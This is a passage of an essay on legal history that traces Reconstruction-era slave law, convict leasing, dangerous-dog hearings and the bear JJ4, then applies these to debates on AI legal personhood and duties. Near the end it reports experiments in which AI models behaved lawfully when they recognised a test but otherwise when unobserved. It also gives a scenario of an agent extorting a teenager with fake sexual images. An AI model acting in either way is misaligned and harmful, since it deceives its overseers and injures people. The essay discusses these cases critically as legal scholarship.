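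Virginia passed its own vagrancy law in January 1866. General Alfred Terry, the Union commander there, forbade officials to enforce it and predicted that it would create "slavery in all but its name".

The 1866 Act did not give Black men the right to vote or serve on juries, so a Black defendant could still face twelve white jurors. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly. In 1868 two white men in Kentucky murdered several members of a Black family. The state did not allow Black witnesses to testify against white defendants, so federal prosecutors tried the men in a federal court, which the Act permitted in cases "affecting persons" who could not enforce their rights in state courts. The jury convicted them. In *Blyew v. United States* (1872) the Supreme Court overturned the convictions because, in its view, a criminal case affected only the government and the accused. The Court held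 that the case did not affect the witnesses, and that it could not affect the murdered woman named in the indictment because she was dead.

### The exception for punishment

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". Congress took the wording almost unchanged from the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which had barred slavery from the territory north of the Ohio River. Senator Charles Sumner had proposed declaring all persons equal before the law, but the Senate preferred the familiar wording. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 repeated the exception.

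After slavery ended, Southern states leased prisoners to railways, mines and plantations. The laws that filled the prisons no longer had to mention race. In 1876 Mississippi made the theft of any pig or cow grand larceny, punishable by up to five years in prison. The state held 272 convicts in 1874 and 1,072 at the end of 1877, most of them Black.

Convict leasing removed slaveholders' financial interest in keeping workers alive, since a company lost little if a leased convict died. In 1883, a Southern delegate told a national charities conference how employers thought about these prisoners: "One dies, get another." Alabama, the last state to lease out its convicts, stopped in 1928.

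Woody Ruffin, a Virginia state convict whom a contractor had put to work on a railway, killed a guard in Bath County. The state tried him in Richmond, and he argued that Virginia's bill of rights entitled him to a jury from the area where the killing happened. In *Ruffin v. Commonwealth* (1871), the state's highest court upheld his death sentence, ruling that the bill of rights applied to free men and that a convict was "for the time being the slave of the State". Six years after abolition, a court was again holding a man fully responsible while denying him rights that other defendants had, now because of his conviction rather than his birth.

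American courts have since recognized many rights of prisoners, but the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery and involuntary servitude still has an exception for punishment of crime. Colorado's voters removed a similar exception from their state constitution in 2018, and several other states have done the same.

### War, revolt and politics

Legal reasoning had some part in ending slavery. In 1783 Chief Justice William Cushing told a Massachusetts jury that slavery was incompatible with the state's new constitution, which declared all men born free and equal. But few people in Massachusetts were enslaved, and the constitution he relied on was the product of a revolution. In the South, judges for generations accepted the tension between punishing slaves as persons and treating them as property, without concluding that slavery had to end.

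Force had more effect. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose in 1791, and by 1804 they and their allies had defeated the French and founded Haiti. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined a revolt at the end of 1831. The authorities executed more than 300 people, and the killings strengthened the campaign in Britain that led to the Act of 1833. In the United States, large numbers of enslaved people escaped to the Union army during the Civil War, and about 180,000 Black soldiers served in that army.

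The payments to slaveholders show how much compensation depended on power. Slaveholders everywhere could make the same legal claim, that the government was taking their property. British owners had influence in Parliament and received £20 million. In 1825 France made Haiti promise 150 million francs, mainly to compensate former colonists, so people who had freed themselves had to pay for their freedom. When Congress ended slavery in Washington in 1862, it paid loyal owners an average of up to $300 for each person and let Black witnesses testify about the claims. Confederate slaveholders had lost the war by 1865, and the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids the United States or any state to pay a claim "for the loss or emancipation of any slave".

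## Present-day dog hearings and destruction orders

Courts still decide whether individual animals, usually dogs, should be killed for attacking people. In English criminal law the dog is never the defendant, but the hearing can sound very much like its trial because witnesses may describe what it did, how it normally behaves and whether somebody provoked it.

### Destruction orders in England and Wales

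Under the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, the owner of a dog and anyone else in charge of it at the time commit an offence if the dog is dangerously out of control, meaning that people have good reason to fear it will injure someone. The prosecution does not have to prove that the owner intended harm or knew the dog was dangerous. If the dog kills a person, the owner can go to prison for up to fourteen years.

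After a conviction, the court may make a destruction order, which requires the dog to be killed, even if nobody was hurt. If the dog injured someone, the court must make the order unless it is satisfied that the dog would not be a danger to public safety, as the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order* explains. The court must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether its owner or keeper is "a fit and proper person" to be in charge of it. The defence must prove that the dog is safe. *30 years of the Dangerous Dogs Act*, from the barristers' chambers 1MCB, calls this unusual because most statutes place the burden of proof on the prosecution.

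The original Act did not provide for this individual assessment. Until June 1997, a court that convicted an owner whose dog had injured someone while dangerously out of control had to order the dog's destruction, whatever its usual temperament. Parliament then added the exception for safe dogs, and in 2014 it required courts to consider the dog's temperament and the owner's fitness.

A court can also make a contingent destruction order, which spares the dog as long as its owner keeps it under proper control. Under section 4A of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, the court can require a muzzle or a lead, ban the dog from certain places, or have a male dog neutered if that would make it less dangerous. If these conditions would make the dog safe, the court should not order immediate destruction, according to the principles quoted in *Dangerous dog prosecutions* by the law firm VHS Fletchers. The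 firm warns owners that legal argument alone is unlikely to succeed and that they will almost always need an expert in dog behaviour.

The *Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997* added section 4B, which lets a justice of the peace order the destruction of a seized dog when the authorities are not prosecuting anyone, perhaps because they cannot find the owner. This is the nearest thing in English law to a case against the dog, but the justice applies the same test of public safety and does not decide whether the dog or any person has committed an offence.

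If a court convicts someone other than the dog's owner and orders the dog destroyed, the owner can appeal to the Crown Court against the order. Nobody may kill the dog until the time for appealing has passed and any appeal is over. The court can make the offender pay for kennelling and killing the dog.

### Banned types and the XL Bully

Section 1 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* also bans certain types of dog, and lets a minister add any type that appears "to be bred for fighting" or to have the characteristics of one that is. The government used this power to add the XL Bully, a large, muscular dog, after a series of fatal attacks. Since 31 December 2023 it has been illegal to breed, sell or give away an XL Bully in England and Wales, and since 1 February 2024 it has been illegal to own one without a certificate of exemption. Owners had to neuter, microchip and insure their dogs, and must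 keep them muzzled and on a lead in public. They obtained certificates for more than 50,000 dogs.

Officials identify an XL Bully by its size and build, not by its behaviour, so a dog that has never bitten anyone can face destruction. The court can spare the dog if it is satisfied that the dog would not endanger the public. Even then, the court orders its destruction unless the owner gets it exempted from the breed ban within two months, a period the court can extend. The Crown Prosecution Service's note *“Section 1 dogs” and other dogs* suggests that courts also consider who will walk the dog, where it will live and whether the owner has relevant convictions. If the police have released the dog to its owner while the case continues, called "dog bail" in the note, the court can take any breach of the conditions into account.

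### Taro and New Jersey's vicious-dog law

In the United States, the procedure usually begins with a complaint from the injured person or an animal control officer. A judge or health official then holds a hearing to decide whether the dog meets the legal definition of "vicious" or "dangerous". Girgen (2003) explains in *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals* that the usual result is an order to confine the dog securely. If confinement would not protect the public, the judge can order the dog killed or removed from the area.

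New Jersey's statute favours the dog's owner more than English law does. An animal control officer who has reasonable cause to believe that a dog has killed or seriously injured someone must seize it and notify the owner, who can ask for a hearing. The municipality must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The court may not declare a dog vicious for injuring someone if anyone provoked it, and the municipality must prove that nobody did. An owner who loses can appeal to the Superior Court, which hears the case afresh, and the dog is not destroyed while the appeal is pending.

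The best-known case under New Jersey's law concerned Taro, a 110-pound, three-year-old Akita. Officials in Bergen County seized Taro for allegedly biting its owner's ten-year-old niece, and on 11 February 1991 a judge ordered its death. The family said the girl had provoked Taro with a drumstick and the dog had only swiped at her with its paw. The plastic surgeon who treated her testified that she had lost 15 to 20 per cent of her lip and that only a bite could have caused the wound. Taro had also reportedly attacked three other dogs, killing one that was tied up in its own yard.

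The owner appealed, and from March 1991 the county sheriff kept Taro alongside the police dogs for $18 a day. A state court upheld the order in October 1993, and the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to review the case. The state assembly then spent an hour debating a bill to release Taro. One member called the dog "a scourge on society", while the bill's sponsor, who had also sponsored the vicious-dog law, argued that the courts were misapplying that law. The assembly deadlocked, so the sponsor withdrew the bill.

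At the end of January 1994 the new governor, Christine Todd Whitman, kept a campaign promise to save Taro. She required the dog to leave New Jersey for good and to have a new owner, and she made both the old and new owners liable for any future harm. Taro left the jail on 10 February. The case had cost more than $100,000. Nearly three years of kennelling at $18 a day comes to only about $19,000, so the appeals must have made up most of the cost.

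Whitman used her power to return forfeited property. Newspapers called her decision a pardon, but a governor can pardon only a person. Girgen describes the case as a rare one in which an animal benefited from its status as property.

### Are these animal trials?

Girgen argues that courts have largely stopped prosecuting animals but that people still punish them. She describes hearings like Taro's as the last vestiges of the old trials. In most cases, she says, someone kills the animal without a charge, a lawyer or a hearing. No law requires anyone to report such killings, so she cannot say how many there are. She thinks people kill these animals partly for revenge and partly to restore a hierarchy in which humans rank above other animals. She wants the accused animals to have more due process.

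Her evidence of revenge is strong, but it comes from outside the hearings. In Georgia, an off-duty police officer shot a chained dog eleven days after it mauled his daughter, although its owner planned to have a vet put it down the next day. A jury acquitted the officer of cruelty. In 1997, a circus trainer shot a caged tiger that had just bitten his brother. Some of her older courtroom examples are almost comic, such as the case of an Indiana justice of the peace who fined a chimpanzee five dollars for smoking in public.

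The main reply to Girgen is that dog hearings are civil safety measures. On this view, the government must let owners object before it destroys their property, and a dog's history matters only because it helps predict what the dog will do next. Procedure in both countries supports this view, since the owner receives the notice, hires the lawyer and brings the appeal. In New Jersey, an owner can give up the dog instead of asking for a hearing, and officials can then kill it, which suggests that the right to a hearing belongs to the owner rather than the dog.

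Considering a dog's past attacks is consistent with both punishment and prevention. A judge may think a burglar with earlier convictions deserves a longer sentence, but a dog's earlier attacks are also evidence that it will attack again. The English test also considers the owner's fitness, which has nothing to do with the dog's guilt. A dog that has hurt someone could therefore be spared because its owner is careful, even though a gentle dog with an irresponsible owner could be destroyed. These outcomes are reasonable if the aim is to prevent bites, though they would be strange as punishment for the dog.

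Individual assessment gives the owner of an XL Bully a way to rebut the presumption that dogs of this type are dangerous. The court examines the dog's temperament even if it has hurt nobody and there is nothing to punish, so the assessment is less of an inquiry into blame than it looks. Medieval courts, by contrast, tried pigs for something they had already done, usually killing or injuring a child.

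The law's treatment of provocation is the best evidence for Girgen's view. Provocation matters to safety, because a dog that bites only when someone hits it is less dangerous than one that attacks passers-by. But New Jersey's statute excuses a provoked dog even if it would probably react the same way again. It also excuses a dog that kills another domestic animal if that animal was the aggressor, much as Quintus Mucius asked which ram had started the fight. If safety were the only concern, a judge would weigh provocation as one factor among others, as an English court can.

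New Jersey's rule may therefore reflect a feeling that a provoked dog is not to blame. It may also exist for the owner's sake, because it seems unfair to lose a dog that somebody else tormented. Roman jurists made a similar exception for provoked horses without thinking that a horse could be at fault, so the New Jersey rule does not have to mean that dogs can be blamed.

Courts do not always excuse a dog that had an obvious reason to bite. In the mid-1980s an American sheepdog called Bootsie bit its owner's 87-year-old mother once on the neck after she had a heart attack and fell on top of it, and she died. The judge declared Bootsie vicious and gave the owners a choice between having the dog killed and keeping it at home for the rest of its life, neutered and with its fangs removed. They chose to keep it.

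Sending a dog away, as Whitman did, makes little sense as either punishment or protection. Moving Taro from New Jersey to New York did not make it any less dangerous. When a newspaper reported that its new home was in the village of Pleasantville, the village complained to New York's governor. Officials in New Hampshire and Oregon also spared condemned dogs on condition that they moved elsewhere. Officials probably chose exile mainly because it ended cases that had become embarrassing.

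### The bear JJ4

A wild animal has no owner to defend it. On 5 April 2023, Andrea Papi was found dead in the woods near Caldes, in the Italian province of Trento. He was 26 and had been on a training run, according to Minciotti (2026) in *Trentino, in nome di Andrea Papi un numero verde per segnalare orsi*. Genetic tests identified the bear that killed him as JJ4, a 17-year-old female. The province had already ordered JJ4 killed in 2020 after an earlier attack, but opponents had challenged that order in court, according to labusa.info's *Si cerca JJ4, ecco tutta la storia giudiziaria dell'orsa da abbattere*.

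The province captured JJ4 and locked it in an enclosure at Casteller, near the city of Trento. Italy's environmental research institute, ISPRA, put the bear's behaviour in the most dangerous category and recommended removing it immediately. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), the president of the province issued a decree on 27 April that authorized killing JJ4, although he accepted that the bear was no longer a serious and imminent danger because it was in a secure enclosure.

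Several animal-protection associations sued to annul the decree, arguing that the province could keep the bear in captivity permanently instead. The regional administrative court refused to stop the killing. On 14 July 2023 Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, suspended the order as disproportionate but kept JJ4 in captivity. According to *Nota all'ordinanza della Terza Sezione del Consiglio di Stato n.2915 del 2023* (Campanaro, 2023), a note by a lawyer for one of the associations, the judges also thought the order was inconsistent with European and constitutional rules protecting animals.

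The regional court still disagreed. Under the European Union's Habitats Directive, a government may capture or kill a brown bear only for certain reasons, such as public safety, and only if it has no satisfactory alternative. The regional court thought this meant no satisfactory alternative to removing the bear from the wild, and that the authorities could then choose between captivity and killing, since both removed it from its habitat. The court feared that the Council of State's approach would stop the authorities from considering costs, the shortage of suitable enclosures, the safety of keepers or the welfare of a wild bear in a cage. In December 2023 it asked the Court of Justice whether captivity had to take priority over killing.

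On 19 July 2025 the province announced that it had moved JJ4 to a bear park in Germany's Black Forest. LAV, one of the associations, welcomed the move in *Dopo più di due anni l'orsa JJ4 finalmente fuori dal lager* (2025), but complained that the bear had spent more than two years in a space no bigger than a dog run, although LAV had offered to pay for a refuge in Romania. On 17 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that it no longer needed to answer the regional court, because the order to kill JJ4 no longer applied. The regional court had pointed out that the associations might still claim damages, but the Court of Justice considered this hypothetical.

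None of these courts had to decide whether JJ4 was to blame for Papi's death. LAV said it wanted the Court of Justice to recognize a right to life for bears involved in accidents with people, but the regional court had asked only how to apply a directive that protects species. The associations, which had no property at stake, got the bear a better hearing than most dogs receive. Without the suspension they obtained, the province could have killed JJ4 two years before the move to Germany.

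Forest rangers shot another bear in the province, KJ1, in July 2024 after it injured a French tourist. An association challenged the order to kill the bear and sought damages, but the Council of State rejected its appeal in May 2026 (Provincia autonoma di Trento, *Orsi, legittimo l'abbattimento di KJ1 per il Consiglio di Stato*, 2026).

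## Arguments from slavery and animal trials in the debate about AI

A court can decide what to do with a dog or a bear without asking whether the animal understood the law. Software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer for users, are a harder case because they can read a statute and to some extent adjust their conduct to it. Lawyers and philosophers have looked to slavery for precedents. Some want to borrow its liability rules, and some once used its vocabulary for machines that people own. Others cite it as a legal category that failed, or as a warning against denying protection to a being that deserves it. A smaller group proposes putting robots on trial, which invites comparison with the animal trials.

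### Contracts and the peculium

A Roman slave could run a shop or command a ship for a master hundreds of miles away. Early Roman law bound only the people who made a contract, so an unpaid supplier had no claim against the master. The supplier could not sue the slave either. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that this made outsiders reluctant to trade with slaves. As slave-run businesses multiplied after the second century BC, the praetors gradually introduced six legal actions that let outsiders sue the master.

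The best-known legal action concerned the *peculium*, a fund that some slaves managed with their masters' permission. The master legally owned the fund, but the slave traded with it independently, and the master owed outsiders no more than it contained. According to Chesterman, the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo called this a "proto-limited liability company". Andrew Katz (2008) and Pagallo (2013) compared the arrangement with the position of AI systems, and Pagallo considered creating a digital *peculium*. The owner of an AI agent would set aside a sum, and anyone who traded with the agent could claim up to that amount.

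Heine and Quintavalla think writers on AI have paid too much attention to this one action. The table lists all six actions and the uses Heine and Quintavalla suggest for them.

| Action | When an outsider could use it | What the master owed | Suggested use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exercitoria* | The slave commanded a ship | All debts within the authorized business | The owner answers for the agent's assigned tasks |
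| *Institoria* | The slave managed a shop or other business | All debts within the authorized business | The same |
| *Quod iussu* | The master ordered or later approved the deal | The whole debt | Separate rules for particular functions |
| *De peculio* | The slave traded with his fund | Up to the value of the fund | A limit fixed in advance |
| *De in rem verso* | The master gained from the deal | Up to the gain | An owner who profits pays, even if nobody can tell whether the human or the AI erred |
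| *Tributoria* | The master knew the slave was trading with the fund's stock | A share of the stock, with no priority for the master | Owners of agents that fix prices together pay into a common pool |

Suppose a company gives a purchasing agent a fund of €10,000, and the agent runs up debts of €12,000 to a supplier and €4,000 to the company itself. Under the *actio de peculio*, the company could first deduct the €4,000 it was owed, leaving €6,000 for the supplier. Under the *actio tributoria*, the company and the supplier would share the fund in proportion to their claims, and the supplier would get €7,500. If the company had ordered the purchase, it would owe the full €12,000.

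Heine and Quintavalla conclude that lawmakers should offer several remedies for different situations and add to them gradually, as the praetors did, without copying Roman law itself. They also suggest that AI might start with limited liability, so that owners can experiment without risking bankruptcy. Their history supports this suggestion less well, because most historians think the praetors introduced unlimited liability first. One historian, Luuk de Ligt, argues for the reverse, and Heine and Quintavalla admit that the evidence cannot settle the question. Limited liability would also leave suppliers and customers to bear the losses while owners learned from their mistakes.

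Chesterman objects that long-discarded laws associated with slavery are not the strongest case for a new legal structure. States can already create companies and require owners to insure against harm. Chesterman also warns that if the law made an AI system liable in its own right, the system might own nothing with which to compensate its victims. A *peculium* would partly meet that objection because it would contain some money, but compulsory insurance could do the same without drawing on slave law.

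### Handing over a machine

The *peculium* covered contracts, but when a slave committed theft or caused damage, the Roman owner could either pay the penalty or surrender the slave. The same choice would often favour the owner of a machine. If a delivery robot worth €5,000 caused €20,000 of damage, its owner would hand it over and save €15,000.

The rule would work even less well for software. A company could surrender one copy of a program, keep the others and lose almost nothing, but if it had to surrender every copy, it might lose far more than the value of the damage. The owner's liability under Roman law also usually ended if the slave died before trial, so under the same rule a company could escape a claim by deleting the program. The Roman rule most worth borrowing is the one that made owners fully liable if they knew of the wrong and could have prevented it.

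Roman jurists also probably would not have applied their rules for slaves to a machine. They held slaves responsible because slaves, like other people, could reason and do wrong. Heine and Quintavalla acknowledge that a claimant had to prove the slave's fault, and suggest that for AI a court might look instead for a "mistake" or "unpredictable behaviour", which is closer to the Roman test for a horse that kicked.

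### Bryson's "slaves" and Gunkel's reply

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) used the language of slavery to argue that robots should have no legal or moral responsibility. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not "people you own". She argued that people should answer for what robots do because people build them and determine their goals, directly or indirectly. She compared blaming a military robot with blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib prison, when the ultimate responsibility lay with their chain of command. She also worried that people would give machines time and attention they could give one another.

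Bryson put the main duty on manufacturers, who must build only robots to which their owners owe nothing. Manufacturers should back up a robot's memory continuously, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape where they can. Nobody would then hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building.

Bryson later gave up the slogan. In the blog post *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she wrote that she had assumed everyone agreed humans cannot be slaves, so she had thought the word would make it obvious that robots are not human. She had since realized that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history. She kept her argument, however. In a 2016 addition to the post, she agreed that people should not own moral subjects, meaning beings to which they have moral obligations, and concluded that they should not manufacture any.

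The philosopher David Gunkel criticized proposals to revive slave law for robots in a 2023 book, calling them "Slavery 2.0". According to the abstract of the relevant chapter, reprinted by the blog barnoldlaw (2023), slavery seems to offer a place for robots between person and thing but creates worse problems than it solves. *Person, Thing, Robot*, Smith's (2023) review of the book, quotes a passage in which Gunkel adds that reviving slave law would serve the norms of one culture and that extending it to others "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism".

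Gunkel's objection to an intermediate status applies better to writers who borrow from Roman law than to Bryson. The slave codes held people responsible for crimes while denying them standing, whereas Bryson would give a robot neither responsibility nor standing, just as the law gives neither to a dishwasher. Besides giving offence, the word "slave" therefore described her proposal poorly.

Bryson also wrote that cruelty is greatest when powerful people dehumanize those beneath them. That may often be true, but Judge Ruffin accepted Lydia's humanity in 1829 and still held that a master's power over a slave must be absolute.

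### Did a mixed status make the law incoherent?

Most legal systems distinguish between subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) argue in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that slaves were a hybrid of the two, and that this made the law contradict itself. They fear that advanced AI could cause similar contradictions. If a country let people marry companion robots but still classed the robots as objects, a robot could be a spouse without being able to consent to the marriage, pay tax or exercise any rights over an adopted child.

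The same machine might also have a different legal status in different places. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot named Sophia, though the legal effect is unclear. In 2024, Utah passed a law that denies AI legal personhood.

Alexander and colleagues' history of Rome is unreliable. They write that Roman slaves "had no formal duties under the law", but slaves faced prosecution for most crimes and, once freed, could be held personally liable for a theft they had committed while enslaved. They also mention that nobody could sue a slave, but someone who is immune from lawsuits can still have legal duties.

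They also suggest that efforts to reconcile the two sides of a slave's status led to reforms that may have contributed to the abolition of slavery. Yet Justinian's compilers kept both slavery and noxal surrender in 533. The praetors' legal actions probably made slavery more useful to owners by encouraging outsiders to do business with slaves.

The American evidence is stronger but supports a narrower conclusion. Alexander and colleagues point to the dispute over counting slaves for representation, the conflicts between free and slave states, and the *Dred Scott* decision, which they say contributed to the Civil War. These conflicts were serious, but most arose because governments disagreed about whether slavery should exist. Even if Virginia had treated slaves purely as property, it would still have clashed with free states over those who escaped. Southern courts punished slaves as persons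 and sold them as property for generations without the legal system breaking down.

The useful warning for AI is therefore that if one state recognizes a machine as a person and its neighbour does not, their courts will disagree about the machine's contracts and property, even if each state's own law is consistent.

Alexander and colleagues would keep today's AI systems as objects. They think some future systems with sufficiently humanlike abilities may have to become persons in the same sense as human beings, with rights that a government cannot remove at will. They expect any status in between to fail. Chesterman (2026) is more cautious. He thinks most legal systems could give AI some kind of personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He lists as one option a law reserving legal personality for human beings and their institutions, which Utah's statute partly does.

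### Legal actors

O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose the kind of intermediate status that Alexander and colleagues reject. An AI agent would be a "legal actor" if the law treated its actions as its own and imposed duties on it, even if it had no rights. Courts already recognize that some people, such as small children, have rights but few or no duties, so O'Keefe et al. see no logical obstacle to an entity having duties but no rights. They agree that we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

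"Law-Following AI" warns about "AI henchmen", agents that will break the law for whoever controls them. In one scenario, a criminal group's agent finds a sixteen-year-old who has made money on cryptocurrency, creates fake sexual images of him and threatens to send them to his classmates unless he pays. A human employee would have a legal duty to refuse this work, but the software currently has none. The paper proposes giving AI agents such duties. Developers and users would remain responsible, and would also have to make sure their agents follow the law.

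Crimes usually require intent, and O'Keefe et al. offer two answers to the objection that software has none. First, an intention may consist largely of a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an AI system could have without feeling anything. Second, courts already infer a human defendant's intent from behaviour, and could do the same for an AI system.

A simpler approach would treat an AI system as breaking the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, thinks this test will become hard to apply. An agent may copy itself, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase its own memory, and a jury cannot easily imagine a human doing these things. The test also cannot work for a law that applies only to AI. Finally, an employer is normally liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee actually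 committed one, so a similar rule for AI would require the AI agent to have real duties.

O'Keefe et al. mention slavery only for completeness. Their statement that enslaved people had no legal rights is slightly too strong, but it is a fair description of most slave law.

The proposal for law-following agents also differs from the slave codes because it requires an agent to refuse its owner's illegal orders, while the codes were meant to make people obey their owners. The nearest Roman parallel is the jurists' argument about slaves who committed crimes on command, but those slaves risked death if they refused, whereas a developer can try to build refusal into an agent without threatening anyone.

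Developers may not be able to do this reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites experiments in which AI models behaved well when they recognized a test but differently when they thought nobody was checking. She calls this danger "performative compliance". An agent that had learned only to appear lawful could pass inspection and then break the law.

Hernandez Delgado is more optimistic about the legal side. Spanish law recognizes entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and associations of flat owners, and Britain has investment funds called authorised unit trusts. These bodies have their own tax identity and separate assets, and claimants or regulators can take action against them. She would also give an AI agent separate assets, and would require official approval before anyone used it.

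These examples count against the claim that every intermediate status must fail. But human managers make a fund's decisions, and the fund can hold assets and take part in legal proceedings, which gives it some of the standing that slave law withheld. A fund therefore has rights as well as duties, even though it lacks full personhood.

Rewarding an AI agent raises a similar problem. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil in which human intermediaries would hold enforceable contracts on an agent's behalf and promise to pass on the benefit in whatever form the agent requests. The agent could not enforce that promise, so it would depend entirely on the intermediaries' good faith.

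### Whether duties call for protection

O'Keefe et al. also raise the strongest moral worry about their own proposal. They write that since abolition, the law has recognized every natural being that can respond to legal reasoning as a holder of rights, because all such beings are human. If an AI system could respond to legal reasoning, someone would have to explain why it should have only duties. They leave open whether AI could have interests that the law ought to protect, and they doubt that societies could withhold rights indefinitely once AI agents became economically and socially important. O'Keefe adds that imposing duties would make it easier to grant rights later but would not oblige anyone to do so.

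The history of slavery, including Virginia's long use of courts without juries, gives little support to the idea that duties lead to rights. The moral worry also depends on a link between the ability to follow a law and the ability to suffer, which may not hold for machines. Human beings can usually do both, but a pig can suffer without being able to follow a law, and a program might follow a law without feeling anything. If a being deserves protection because it can be harmed, its ability to obey a statute is weak evidence that it deserves any. Enslaved people's claim to freedom did not rest on their fitness to stand trial either, since an enslaved infant had the same claim.

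Slaveholders had no real doubt that the people they held were human, as their own laws, purchases and arguments in court showed. They denied an obvious claim because they profited from denying it. Some people reason that because earlier societies were wrong about slaves, ours may be wrong about machines, but this misdescribes slavery as an honest mistake about a difficult question.

Chesterman calls the comparison between emancipation and recognition of machines "powerful but perilous". He thinks equating AI with oppressed people risks trivializing what the struggle for human rights achieved, and ignores the difference between feeling something and imitating it. Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale, whom he counts among the more cautious scholars, rejected robot rights on metaphysical, ethical and legal grounds in a 2024 paper. Chesterman's practical concern is that if a machine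 became a person, its makers could shift the blame to it.

But Chesterman also draws a doubtful lesson from emancipation, that the law extends rights to new groups when there is "undeniable moral evidence" for doing so. The law permitted slavery for centuries despite such evidence, and revolt, war and politics did more to end it. A society that waits for undeniable evidence before extending rights may still fail to act on it.

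He is also too confident that AI cannot be conscious. He says in one sentence that consciousness does not emerge from computation and that we do not understand it even in ourselves, but the second claim is a reason to doubt the first. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, points out that prominent theories trace consciousness to certain ways of processing information. For all we know, future AI systems might process information in those ways, so Bales thinks we should take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. He also discusses the philosopher Moosavi, who sees no reason to expect future AI to have moral status, but who sets aside systems with the full range of human mental capacities, which have the strongest claim to it.

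This uncertainty is also a problem for Bryson's solution, because manufacturers can avoid building machines that deserve protection only if they know which features would make a machine deserve it. Bryson discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's advice to err on the side of caution, and answers that caution can also do harm, because people may give machines care and resources that other people need. She is right, but this is a reason to limit precautions, not to dismiss the possibility that some machines could deserve protection.

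A cautious legislature could protect AI systems without granting them full personhood. Alexander and colleagues note that the law already protects the welfare of animals while classing them as objects, and could do the same for AI. Such a law could forbid certain treatment of systems that might suffer without letting them sue or own property. Its weakness, as with animal welfare law, is that the protected being could not enforce it. But the case for it rests on the chance that a machine can suffer, and does not depend on comparing machines with enslaved people.

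### Putting robots on trial

A few legal scholars want procedures for trying robot criminals and punishing them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destruction. Chesterman cites Christina Mulligan's *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) and Ying Hu's *Robot Criminals* (2019) for this idea.

Such a trial could give injured people a public condemnation of what had happened, which historians think was one function of the animal trials. In 1494, for example, a judge near Clermont declared his horror at a pig's crime. Trying an AI system would also have one advantage over trying a pig, because an AI system can process the rule it has broken.

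But reprogramming a robot to prevent another injury is a safety measure, like muzzling a dog, and a court can order it without finding anyone guilty. Deterrence is also a weak reason for a trial. The court at Leiden hoped in 1595 that killing one dog would deter the rest, whereas a developer who finds a fault in a program can correct every copy it controls. If a robot's memory were kept on a server, as Bryson recommends, destroying the robot would achieve little and would mainly serve the people watching.

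Trying a robot could also draw attention away from the people responsible. The court at Savigny hanged the sow and left its owner unpunished. Other courts penalized owners, so trying a robot would not have to excuse the company that made it. But the company would still have a strong incentive to blame the robot.

Alexander and colleagues briefly mention the medieval background, but they conflate separate practices. They say that Europeans sometimes thought harmful animals and objects contained evil spirits, and treated them as legal subjects under the deodand. But the deodand was a forfeiture, not a trial, and Dinzelbacher found no mention of demons in the lay courts' records.

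Their modern example, *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), is more useful. The named defendant was a cargo, but nobody thinks the wine did wrong. Lawyers use this form of action so that a court can decide who gets the property even if the owner is unknown or absent. A court could use a similar procedure to seize or shut down an AI agent whose operator it could not find, much as an English justice can order the destruction of a dangerous dog without prosecuting anyone.
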